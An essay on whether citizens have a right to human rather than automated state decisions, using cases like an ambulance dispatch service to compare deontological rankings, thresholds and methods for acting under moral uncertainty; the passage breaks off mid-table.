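An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one person took the trouble to investigate. Cases like hers make a right to a human decision attractive. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered four grounds for a general right of this kind against the state and rejected all of them.

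Huq's first candidate is accuracy. Courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they accept some wrongful convictions. Huq infers that people have a right to a system that makes few enough errors, but not to a correct decision in every case. He thinks machines usually make fewer errors than humans at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that a forecasting program could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He considers errors that fall mainly on one race a serious problem, but one that human officials cause too. In any case, an objection based on accuracy fails the performance test, which assumes that the machine is accurate.

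People may also want to take part in decisions about themselves, even if it doesn't change the result. American law seems to recognise this interest, because it lets a defendant represent himself even when a lawyer would do better. Huq thinks the law instead protects the defendant's choice of who speaks for him, since most defendants choose a lawyer. He also doubts that human officials are more respectful than machines. A welfare claimant may feel humiliated when a stranger goes through her failings and quickly ranks her, and may prefer a program that can't look down on her. This is a good reply to the claim that machines make people feel worse, but a weaker reply to the argument from recognition respect, because an institution can fail to treat a woman as a person without making her feel bad.

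Taylor's case suggests a more practical reason to take part: she had information that the software lacked. Huq replies that reviewers add errors as well as remove them. Suppose that software refuses housing to 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, and reviewers correct 40 refusals. But 300 of the other 900 also appeal, and reviewers wrongly approve 45. Errors have risen from 100 to 105. These figures are invented, but Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk scores less accurate by overriding them. He adds that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case.

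Huq also points to American federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, almost doubling in some places. This evidence is weaker, because the judges may have been responding to differences between offenders. Huq doubts that they were, partly because some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

The evidence about probation officers is less relevant to Taylor's case than Huq suggests. An officer who overrides a risk score replaces one prediction with another, whereas an official who finds that a database has confused two people corrects a factual error. The arithmetic also gives equal weight to a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant. Criminal courts reject that assumption, since they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Huq has a good answer for housing, though,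 because if homes are scarce, an applicant who doesn't qualify takes one from somebody who does.

Huq would rather have reviewers spend their time testing the whole system, because correcting a database helps everyone it misdescribes, including those who never appeal. He thinks the main question about Taylor is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. This answer is incomplete, because a state that learns it has refused a particular woman by mistake owes her a correction, even if it is entitled to run a system that it knows will sometimes go wrong. The same duty applies when human clerks make mistakes, so it supports a way of correcting errors rather than a right to an initial decision by a human.

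The third ground is that people deserve a reasoned decision about them as individuals. Huq observes that officials often give no reasons, as when police officers stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a machine's designers have already supplied reasons by choosing what it should predict and from which data. But a reason for adopting a system doesn't justify refusing Taylor a home, just as a good reason for having speed limits doesn't show that a particular driver was speeding.

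As for individual treatment, human officials also rely on generalisations, and a machine can use evidence about an individual. Huq finds one version of the objection more interesting and illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen was not actually blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's eyesight may be faulty. What the friend sees depends on the screen's actual colour at that moment, unlike the owner's statistic.

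Similarly, a statistic about people like the defendant would be the same whether or not he committed the crime. If courts convicted on such evidence, the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's, and that most official uses of machine learning predict the future instead of establishing guilt. The second reply is better, because the defendant also has an interest here. He can avoid punishment by obeying the law only if the evidence against him depends on what he did. But a human judge could also convict on a bare statistic, so the objection is to that kind of proof, not to machines.

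Huq's last ground is the side effects of machine decisions. Because they are cheap, a state may use its powers more often, for instance by launching more drone strikes. Officials may trust the output too readily, power may shift towards whoever holds the data, and the law may stop developing through new judgments. Huq takes these dangers seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because it depends on scattered and often vulnerable people choosing to use it. The worry about drone strikes can survive all three tests. A government might use a more accurate drone more often, strikes by human pilots cost more, and the consent of one person in the target area wouldn't remove the danger to everyone else. But the worry is about consequences, so it belongs in the estimate of welfare. An objection that survives the tests shows a conflict between welfare and duty only if it rests on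 a duty to someone.

### A right to the better decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. By "well-calibrated" he means that the system must not rely on flawed data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect fair procedure, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, under which a forecast is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The introduction to *A Right to a Human Decision* limits such systems to decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to support predictions. It excludes cases with nothing suitable to predict, such as the work of an employee whose performance nobody can measure well, and cases that require an ethical judgment.

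The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), restates the proposal as a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. He thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions, as Lobel already does. One of his examples is eBay, which offers buyers and sellers an automated way to settle disputes. Customers who need it are more inclined to come back than those who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence about courts or hospitals, because frequent customers are probably more likely both to have a dispute and to return, and anyone who dislikes eBay can shop elsewhere.

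Huq's exclusion of ethical judgments is also broader than it may seem, because most critical decisions involve such a judgment. A program can predict which housing applicants will fall behind with the rent, but someone has to decide whether that matters more than how badly they need a home. If people make this choice once, when they design the system, they have to know what a better decision would be.

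### Explanations, and decisions that differ in kind

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, offers a ground that doesn't depend on accuracy. She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to speak up for themselves knowing how an institution works. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to plan around an institution's decisions and to contest them, especially when they can't easily avoid the institution.
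2. They can do neither unless they know which rules it follows and how it applied them.
3. Therefore the institution owes them an explanation.

The claim passes the performance test, because even if Taylor had been ineligible, she would have needed to know why, so that she could check the decision and perhaps qualify next time. It favours a human official only if officials can give an explanation that machines can't. Huq and Coglianese doubt that they can, because human minds are opaque too.

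This kind of reply compares humans and machines as if they did the same job with different defects. Solove and Matsumi reject that comparison in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), arguing that machines decide in a fundamentally different way, by turning a life into quantities and leaving out whatever they can't measure. A college choosing students may want consistency, but also exceptions for unusual applicants and a balanced class. Using only grades and test scores would be the most consistent method, but it would change what the college was selecting for.

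Solove and Matsumi's best example is sentencing. Whether a man committed a burglary has a correct answer, but how long he should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for. A program may predict whether he will reoffend, but it can't determine how much that should count. His chance of reoffending also depends partly on the sentence, because prison can train him for work or bring him into contact with more skilled burglars. Solove and Matsumi worry that judges will give reoffending too much weight just because they have a number for it.

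A machine doesn't wrong anyone merely by making decisions in a fundamentally different way from a person. A calculator and an accountant add differently, but nobody has a right to have an accountant do the sum. The difference matters because it limits how far we can compare machines and people by their performance. If there is no correct sentence for a crime, nobody can count a machine's or a judge's sentencing errors until people agree on what the sentence should achieve.

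### How moral uncertainty weakens both sides

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Courtney Cox (2026) argues that the case for human explanations and the case for better decisions both leave out moral uncertainty, in which someone may know every relevant fact and still not know what she ought to do. This differs from disagreement, which requires at least two people, and from knowing what one wants but expressing it badly to a machine. Cox illustrates the latter with a children's programme in which children ask a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the rubbish.

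Cox begins with explanations. Defenders of human judges want the reasons that justify a decision to match the reasons that produced it, which Cox calls explanatory alignment. A machine may fail to provide this because its workings are too complicated to follow. Even when people can follow them, they may not see why a pattern in the data should count as a reason. Software that explains another program in simpler terms only approximates it, so the match is still imperfect.

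In Cox's invented case, an empty driverless car is speeding towards a busy junction where a van full of law students has broken down. A bystander named Turner hacks the car and steers it to the right, where it hits a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues Turner. Judge Mann is equally confident in two legal theories. Under the first, Turner must pay because she used Primo as a mere means to save others. Under the second, saving the public is a complete defence. Each theory implies that the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.

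Mann has no better way to choose, so he can rationally flip a coin. If it lands in Turner's favour, Mann must decide whether to mention the coin in his written opinion.

| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, giving the coin toss as a reason | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

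The theories agree that the case isn't a toss-up, so an opinion that relies on the coin is wrong on both, and Mann should leave the coin out. His published explanation may then justify the ruling, but it won't give the reason he ruled that way. Cox argues that the same thing happens when a judge leans towards one theory, or breaks the tie by asking which party can better bear the loss. Even an honest and rational judge will therefore often fail to give the explanation that people demand of machines. Vredenburgh, as Cox reads her, excuses human officials because nobody can make them reveal the reasons they acted on.

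The argument succeeds against anyone who demands a perfect match, since human officials can't provide one either. It is weaker against Vredenburgh's position, because Primo needs a stated reason he can challenge on appeal, and other people need a rule they can plan around. Mann's opinion meets both needs if he and other judges treat it as binding in later cases, whatever his actual reasoning was. A language model can write an equally convincing opinion, but it is of little use to the next cyclist unless it also governs what the model decides about him. This difference may be temporary, because a court could test whether a system's later decisions follow the reasons it has given.

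Cox then considers the claim that people have a right only to the better decision. That right is of little use if nobody is sure what "better" means. Engineers usually have to give a machine an objective before it decides anything, and they may be as uncertain as Mann. They could build in the theory they find most plausible, but Cox objects that this violates dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as good on every theory and better on some.

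An ambulance service could make the mistake of building only one moral theory into its dispatch software. Suppose the designers mostly believe it doesn't matter which of two equally ill patients comes first, but think it slightly possible that the earlier caller has a claim to priority. Putting the earlier caller first is no worse on the theory they favour and may avoid a wrong, but software built on that theory alone may choose at random. Relying on one theory also ignores how serious a mistake would be if another were true.

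Building an answer into a program also decides many cases at once. Imagine 100 cases like Primo's. If judges flip a coin in each, they will get about 50 wrong, whichever theory is correct. A program that always follows one theory will get either none wrong or all 100. Someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct would expect 50 errors on average either way, but the program risks wronging the losing party in every case. The judges, however, treat identical cases differently, which is also unfair. Solove and Matsumi see some value in such inconsistency because it may reflect a society's ambivalence.

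Cox therefore thinks the important question is how many cases people should settle at a time. There is no time to reflect during a crash, so the designers of a driverless car must choose a general policy. Courts, by contrast, may exist partly to consider hard cases one by one. Cox admits that she has no general answer, and that deciding case by case can produce results that conflict with those of a rule.

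Engineers are working on systems that treat their objectives as uncertain, and a program could give some weight to several moral theories. But somebody would still have to choose the weights, so a government can't avoid the moral question by promising its citizens the better decision. Estimates of welfare also depend on a choice, because a machine can only do better by some standard, and much of the dispute about sentencing is over which standard to use.

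### Counting broken duties as bad outcomes

A consequentialist can try to remove the conflict by including duties in the calculation. If patients have a claim to a human decision, failing to give them one is a bad outcome, which the ambulance service can count along with deaths. Letting the software decide alone prevents 20 deaths a year but leaves 100,000 callers without a human decision. The harm equals the benefit if going without a human decision is one five-thousandth as bad as a preventable death. If it is worse than that, the service should keep its dispatchers.

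Counting a breach of duty as a bad outcome is useful because someone who objects to the software then has to say roughly how much the objection weighs. But it changes what a duty is. Suppose a surgeon could stop two other surgeons from killing patients for their organs only by killing one patient herself. If killings are simply bad outcomes to minimise, she should do it. Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" in 1974. Most deontologists think she must not kill the patient, because his right limits what she may do to him and doesn't just give her a goal of reducing killings.

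The consequentialist can say that, from the surgeon's own point of view, a killing by her is much worse than a killing by someone else. This gives the verdict deontologists want, but the ranking of outcomes then differs from person to person, so it no longer shows what would be best for everyone. The conflict between her duty and the collective good becomes a conflict between two rankings.

Counting also leaves out whom a duty is owed to. A caller can give up her claim to a human dispatcher, but if she hasn't and the service ignores that claim, it owes the apology to her in particular. Pain, by contrast, is bad whether or not anyone has a right to complain about it. The service could adjust its figures by counting nothing for callers who consent and more for those to whom it has made promises, but it would need a theory of duty to know which adjustments to make.

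Rule-consequentialists avoid some of these problems. A rule against machine sentencing might be among the rules with the best results, for instance if people trusted the courts more under it. A judge should then follow the rule even when software would do slightly better in a particular case, and following it looks much like respecting a duty.

The rule depends on a forecast, though. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem normal to people's children. If he is right and trust in machine courts grows, the best rule may change, and the defendant's claim will disappear with it. Someone who thinks the state owes the defendant a human judge will say that the claim is just as strong even if other people have got used to ignoring it. Exceptions are also a problem for the theory. A rule that allows an exception whenever breaking it would do more good offers no more protection than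 judging each act separately. But if the rule allows too few exceptions, the judge must sometimes follow it when that plainly makes things worse, even though its good results were the only reason for having it.

### Conflicts that survive the tests

Suppose that software predicts better than doctors which emergency patients would survive if given the last intensive-care bed. Most objections to using it are about accuracy, so they don't apply here. But a patient whom the hospital will stop treating can still ask that a doctor take responsibility for that decision, knowing what it means for him. A doctor can do this, even if busy ones often don't, so the objection passes the official test. It no longer holds if the patient has freely agreed to the software's ranking. It is also fairly weak, because any delay may kill another patient.

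Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a transplant that a woman needs to survive. Automation could settle claims faster and at lower cost, which would help most policyholders, and nobody has much reason to object to an automatic approval. But the woman has paid for a promise of cover, and the insurer owes her reasons that it will stand by and a chance to answer them before the refusal becomes final. A claims clerk can fulfil this duty, though one who ignores her breaches it. Software can fulfil it only if the reasons it gives actually control its decisions. The duty therefore favours a person only until machines can meet that condition.

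The conflict is strongest in sentencing. Suppose everyone agrees on one aim for sentencing, and software would prevent more crime than judges do without imprisoning more people. But a sentence also condemns the offender for what he did. If one member of a community must express that condemnation to another, an ordinary judge can do so if she makes the judgment her own, but a machine can't, even if it picks the same number of years. The offender might waive his claim to be sentenced by a person, but his consent may not be enough, because his victim and the public may also want a person to condemn the crime and answer for the sentence.

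| Case | Why collective welfare favours automation | Duty that still favours a person | Effect of free consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | More patients survive | To have a doctor take responsibility for ending a patient's treatment, if there is time | The duty lapses |
| Refusal of life-saving cover | Most claims are settled faster and more cheaply | To give the policyholder binding reasons and hear her answer, as long as software can't | The duty lapses |
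| Sentencing | Less crime for the same amount of imprisonment | To have a person judge and condemn the offender, and answer for the sentence | The offender's claim lapses, but other people's may not |

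## Settling the conflict by ranking one consideration above another

When a duty survives the tests and still conflicts with welfare, the most direct way to settle the conflict is to rank one above the other. Suppose the ambulance service owes every caller a person's judgment before it commits an ambulance. It respects this duty if dispatchers decide (60 preventable deaths a year) or review every decision the software makes (50), and breaches it if callers have to ask for a dispatcher (43) or the software decides alone (40). Assume that a woman whose husband has just collapsed doesn't freely waive the duty by not asking for a dispatcher.

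The main ways philosophers have proposed to set priorities are absolute constraints, strict ordering, thresholds and case-by-case weighing. These can lead the service to different arrangements.

### Absolute constraints

An absolute constraint forbids a kind of act whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and some proposed bans on autonomous weapons have the same form. If the duty to callers is absolute, the service may not let the software decide alone, whether that would save 20 lives a year or 20,000. This verdict is clear, though many people find it hard to accept. It is much less clear when the service can't be sure whether it will breach the duty.

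Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a reviewing dispatcher approves the software's choice without looking at it, so that nobody has judged that caller's case. Over 100,000 calls a year, the service should expect ten such breaches, and if the calls are independent, the chance of at least one is about 99.995%, even though the risk in any one call seems small enough to accept.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with a story about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a woman with a rifle can stop him only by shooting him. Under her moral theory, she may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but never one who has no idea what he is doing. Suppose she may shoot only if the chance that her target is innocent is at most 5%, and the chance is 4% for each skier. She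 may then shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is almost 8%.

Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolutist has no good way to set a limit on acceptable risk. If she tolerates no risk, she has to close the ambulance service, because a dispatcher working without software might also send a vehicle without thinking. If the constraint applies only when a breach is certain, it will almost never apply. Any limit in between raises the problem of the skiers again. Huemer's own example is the criminal courts. Even if they convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the risk of punishing somebody innocent would exceed the limit over millions of trials, so Anscombe's view threatens to forbid criminal justice.

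One reply is that constraints protect individual people rather than sums of them, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. No caller faces more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach on any call, so no particular caller can complain, even though someone will almost certainly go without a person's judgment. This reply suits an ambulance service fairly well, although a patient who rings 50 times a year faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 200.

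Huemer shows that a limit on each person's risk can't be enough. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. Each civilian's risk from the missile is 10%, so the rule permits the missile but not the shot. The rule also needs a limit on the total harm, but a limit on the total caused the problem with the skiers.

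Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, suggests judging each choice separately, so that a series of permissible choices stays permissible however large the combined risk. He admits that this has an awkward result when a single choice carries all the risks. He imagines an alien with a thousand fingers and a thousand buttons. Each button kills a person who has a 1% chance of being innocent, and saves ten innocent people. If the alien may press each button, she may press them all, and may also use a master button that does the same thing. But if the master button is the only one, she faces one choice that is almost certain to kill an innocent person, and an absolutist has to forbid it. Tarsney thinks this is the least implausible place for an absolutist to draw the line.

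A service that installs dispatch software is pressing a master button, because it accepts the risk from every call in a single decision. Suppose dispatchers and software each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per call of committing some absolute wrong, such as letting a caller die because she is a registered organ donor. On Tarsney's approach, the dispatchers may take those risks one call at a time, while the service might be forbidden to install the software. Callers would be no safer with the dispatchers, so this is a poor reason to keep them.

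### Strict ordering

Unlike an absolute constraint, a strict ordering helps the service choose between arrangements that all respect the duty, or between arrangements that all breach it. The service chooses the arrangement that respects the duty best, and considers welfare only to break a tie. If dispatchers respect the duty equally well when they decide and when they review, the service should choose review, because it results in 50 deaths rather than 60.

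A strict ordering also removes the need for a limit on risk, since the service takes the smallest risk available. Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that absolutists can escape the problem about risk only if they compare a risky act with its alternatives. An absolutist might do so by forbidding any act that does not minimize a certain kind of wrong.

But exact ties are rare. Suppose nine callers a year go without a dispatcher's real judgment when dispatchers decide for themselves, and ten do when dispatchers review the software. A strict ordering then requires the service to give up the software, so ten more people die each year so that one more caller gets a dispatcher's judgment.

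In *Absolutist AI* (2023), Mitchell Barrington argues for building absolute constraints into AI systems and proposes rounding as a solution. The system estimates how seriously each option can be expected to breach its duties, rounds the estimates, and compares benefits only if the rounded figures are equal. If the ambulance service rounded to the nearest hundred breaches, nine and ten would both become zero, and it could choose review. Barrington prefers this to ignoring small probabilities, because someone who ignores them can't distinguish a tiny risk of killing one person from the same risk of killing a billion.

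Rounding makes ties more common, but it creates new abrupt thresholds. Forty-nine breaches would round to zero and 51 to a hundred, so a difference of two could outweigh any number of lives. The result also depends on whether the service adds up the risks before rounding, because a 1 in 10,000 risk rounds to zero if each call is rounded separately. Barrington suggests rounding more finely for an agent that has already taken some risks. An ambulance service that did this would have to be more careful with callers in December than in January, because it would have taken more risks by then.

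Barrington also accepts an odd result about uncertainty. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise it will just frighten her. If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was in line, he would have a duty not to pull, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to. But he doesn't know, so the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and the chance of preventing many deaths makes it right to pull. Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, because uncertainty removes the constraint while leaving the possible benefit. The result is more worrying for an institution. Looking in the chamber would always stop Ronnie from doing what he now ought to do, so a service that followed the same rule could have a reason not to investigate its own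 risks.

### Thresholds

Under a strict ordering, the service would have to let any number of people die rather than violate the duty. Threshold deontologists put a limit on that number. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander describes their view that killing or torturing an innocent person becomes permissible or even mandatory once enough lives are at stake. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who defends thresholds, thinks it is plainly false that we should let terrorists destroy a city rather than torture one innocent person.

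Suppose the ambulance service may breach its duty to callers only if this saves at least 30 lives, an invented threshold. The software saves 20 more lives a year than dispatchers deciding for themselves, so it falls short over one year. Over two years it saves 40 and meets the threshold, although only the counting period has changed. Counting over a larger area has the same effect. Two neighbouring services that would each save 20 lives a year fall short separately but meet the threshold if they merge.

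The result also depends on what the software is compared with. Dispatchers who review the software's decisions also respect the duty, and their review saves ten of the 20 lives. Breaching the duty therefore saves only ten more lives a year, so the software needs three years to reach the threshold instead of 18 months.

A threshold deontologist could reply that the service should count lives over the whole period its decision covers. If it signs a five-year contract, it is choosing what happens for five years, so it should count all 50 lives. This is reasonable, but it means that a three-year contract meets the threshold while each of three one-year contracts for the same software falls short.

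She could also say that thresholds are meant for catastrophes, in which a great deal of harm happens at once, so the service shouldn't add up deaths from different years. The service would then never reach the threshold. But after 50 years, 500 people would have died because the service kept to the duty, and each would have lost as much as someone who dies in an earthquake.

The threshold works better as a rate. Letting the software decide alone saves ten lives a year but denies 100,000 callers a person's judgment, which is one life saved per 10,000 calls. That rate is the same over one year or ten, and in one county or two, so the counting problem disappears. But the service now needs a rate that suits this duty. Thirty lives might be a sensible threshold for torturing one person. If the service had to save 30 lives for each call decided without a person, the software would need to save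 three million people a year from among 100,000 callers. Denying a caller a dispatcher's judgment is a much smaller wrong than torture, but somebody has to decide how much smaller it is.

Any figure chosen as the threshold may look invented. Alexander's basic worry, according to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book edited by Heidi Hurd, is that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" and serve only to save deontology from devastating counterexamples. Defenders can answer that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. Nobody knows how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain isn't a heap and a lorryload is, so a threshold can exist even if nobody can locate it exactly. That answer is less help to a service that must decide whether to sign the contract when its estimated gain falls in the blurred region. The service could still pick a number,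 much as legislatures pick a voting age, provided it admits that it could reasonably have picked a slightly different one.

Fixed thresholds also create bad incentives. Critics point out that if 29 people are in danger and the threshold is 30, someone could reach it by leading one more person into danger.

### Ross's weighing

W. D. Ross rejected any fixed order among duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed prima facie duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Ross held that when these duties conflict, a person has to judge which is weightier in the circumstances, though he thought the duty not to harm usually outweighs the duty to help.

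For the ambulance service, someone who follows Ross would weigh each step separately. Moving from human review to a dispatcher on request saves seven lives a year, but callers who don't ask for a dispatcher lose the few seconds of human judgment their case would have received. She could easily accept that. Removing the dispatchers altogether saves three more lives but leaves every caller with no person to turn to, and she might reasonably refuse. She would then choose the dispatcher on request, which a strict ordering excludes because it breaches the duty.

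Weighing also works better under risk. Huemer suggests multiplying the weight of a duty by the chance of breaching it. A 1 in 10,000 chance then counts as one ten-thousandth of a breach, and 100,000 such chances count as ten breaches, so adding up the service's calls produces no strange results. Tarsney thinks deontologists who calculate this way give up most of what was distinctive about their view. The service would be accepting that a large enough benefit could outweigh its duty. But if the duty has enough weight, very few benefits will outweigh it, and most people who believe in duties don't need more than that.

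Critics of Ross usually object that he gives no guidance. Two directors could agree on all the facts and duties, weigh them carefully, and still reach opposite decisions, and the theory would offer no way to tell which of them was wrong. John Rawls complained that a view like this is only half a conception of justice.

The charge is fair but exaggerated. Ross at least tells the directors what to look for, and consistency limits what they can conclude. A director who thinks that seven lives outweigh the duty must think that eight do, if nothing else changes. If she would keep human review in a wealthy district where the figures were the same, she has to name a relevant difference between the districts. But nobody can hold her to this unless she has written down what she weighed and how.

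### Setting out a ranking so that others can check it

Trevor Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* presents a method from artificial intelligence research that makes a ranking explicit. The method labels each argument with the value it promotes and records which arguments attack which. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's value. In his example, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another objects that enterprise deserves a reward. The first person can agree that enterprise deserves a reward and still support the tax increase, because she ranks equality higher.

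The ambulance service could start with these arguments:

- A: The software should decide alone, because this prevents the most deaths. (Value: lives)
- B: The software should not decide alone, because every caller has a claim to a person's judgment. (Value: respect)
- C: The service can't insist on a person's judgment for every call, because some callers die waiting for it. (Value: lives)

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so it stands whether lives or respect ranks higher. If lives rank higher, C defeats B, and A stands. If respect ranks higher, C's attack on B fails, so B stands and defeats A.

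| Ranking | Does C defeat B? | Does B defeat A? | Arguments that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives above respect | Yes | No | A and C |
| Respect above lives | No | Yes | B and C |

Someone who ranks respect higher can therefore admit that callers die waiting and still keep the dispatchers, so more evidence about waiting times won't change her mind. But Bench-Capon lets factual arguments defeat any other argument, whatever the ranking. If an audit found that the software's lower death count came from a recording error, that finding would defeat A even for someone who ranked lives first.

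Some conclusions hold however values are ranked, so people can agree on them without agreeing about values. Bench-Capon illustrates this with Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life as well as infringing her property rights. Bench-Capon sets out all the arguments and finds that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it, whether life ranks above property or property above life. If Carla were a pharmacist who didn't need insulin herself, whether Hal had to compensate her would depend on the ranking.

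The method doesn't test whether each argument has been labelled with the right value, though. Suppose somebody rewrites C to say that a dispatcher with three callers waiting can't give any of them real attention, so insisting on her judgment doesn't show them respect. C is now an argument about respect, like B. An attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds, so the new C defeats B and the software is favored under both rankings. The new argument may well be a good one, but if its author thought of it only after noticing that B was going to win, other people should examine it carefully.

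Bench-Capon assumes that people enter a dispute wanting a particular argument to win, and explains where they should add new arguments to get that result. For example, if an argument succeeds under every ranking of values, they can make it fail under every ranking by attacking it with another argument that promotes the same value. A reviewer can use the same instructions to see where an advocate has added arguments for this purpose.

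### Recording the ranking

The service should write its ranking down before it sees the estimates of deaths, if it can. The record should include:

- the duty, in words precise enough to show which arrangements breach it
- whether the duty is absolute, comes first in a strict ordering, has a threshold, or has to be weighed case by case
- any limit on risk, and whether it applies to each call, each caller or the whole service
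- any threshold, with the period and the alternative arrangement used to calculate the gain
- the arguments on both sides, including the losing ones, and the value behind each
- a result that would have led to the opposite decision.

For instance, the service might write that it will let the software decide alone only if this saves at least one more life per 15,000 calls than human review would, counted over the whole contract. The software saves one more per 10,000 calls, so it qualifies. If it saved only one more per 20,000, the service would keep its reviewers. Writing down the threshold lets a critic who disagrees with it dispute the specific number.

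Several signs suggest that someone has chosen a ranking to fit the answer they wanted. The threshold may fall just below the estimated gain, or the service may count deaths over two years when it reports everything else annually. The record may describe a duty as absolute even though the service already lets software decide which callers hear a recorded message. Someone may also relabel an argument halfway through the discussion.

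None of this proves bad faith. People often find out what they value by thinking through a hard case, and they may honestly revise a ranking as a result. But an honest revision should also apply to other decisions. If the directors now say that saving lives outweighs a caller's claim to a person's judgment, they can apply the new ranking to their earlier refusal to let software rank patients for transfer between hospitals. If the facts are similar and they still don't want to reverse that refusal, the new ranking probably isn't their real reason for buying the dispatch software.

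## Settling the conflict when unsure which theory is right

The ambulance service can write down a ranking only if somebody there believes in one. Suppose a single director has to choose but isn't sure. She thinks it fairly likely that only the number of deaths matters, but also fairly likely that callers have a claim to a person's judgment. Her problem is moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord (2021) write in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that Catholic theologians debated it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but that other philosophers took little interest until the end of the twentieth.

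Methods for acting under moral uncertainty start from credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If the director has a credence of 0.3 in a theory, she thinks it 30% likely to be right. Some methods also need scores for how good or bad each option is on each theory. These are invented scores for the four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Outcome theory | Duty theory |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 0 | 0 |
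| Human reviews every machine decision | 10 | −2 |
| Machine decides with a human on request | 17 | −6 |
| Machine decides alone | 20 | −30 |

Each score compares an arrangement with leaving decisions to the dispatchers, and the unit is the importance of saving one life. The outcome theory counts only preventable deaths. The duty theory's scores are overall verdicts that already include whatever weight the theory gives to the lives saved. On this theory, human review scores only slightly below zero because a person still approves every decision. Letting the machine decide alone scores far lower because no caller can reach a person.

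### Following the likelier theory

The simplest method is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this My Favourite Theory. Under this method, an option is appropriate if and only if the theory in which the person has the highest credence permits it, so the director doesn't need any scores.

She lets the software decide alone if her credence in the duty theory is below 0.5, and leaves every decision to the dispatchers if it is above 0.5. She never picks either middle arrangement, because neither theory ranks one of them first. At a credence of 0.49, she would remove the dispatchers entirely, even though she thinks there is a 49% chance that doing so is seriously wrong.

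The method's result also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose her credence is 0.6 in the outcome theory and 0.4 in the duty theory, so she chooses the software. She then realises that the outcome theory has two versions, one that counts deaths and one that counts years of life lost, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. The duty theory is now her favourite, so she has to keep the dispatchers, even though both versions of the outcome theory favour the software.

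Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, reply that two theories count as one if the person is certain they will never give her different instructions. But most versions of a theory give different instructions in some cases, so they still count separately. Someone might have a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 versions of one view and 0.02 in a rival. The rival would be her favourite theory, though she is 98% sure it is wrong.

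The director could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, which makes the number of versions irrelevant. In the dispatch example, though, she would still choose one of the two extremes, because each theory permits only its top-ranked arrangement. Both methods ignore how much is at stake. Removing the dispatcher on request gains three lives according to the outcome theory, but according to the duty theory it is as bad as losing 24 lives. This is also part of Cox's objection to fixing a machine's objective in advance.

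### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a method that takes the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the overall reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence:

expected choiceworthiness = (credence in theory 1 × score on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × score on theory 2) + …

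The person should choose the option with the highest expected score. If the director's credence in the duty theory is c, her credence in the outcome theory is 1 − c, and letting the machine decide alone has an expected score of 20(1 − c) − 30c = 20 − 50c.

| Arrangement | Expected score | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
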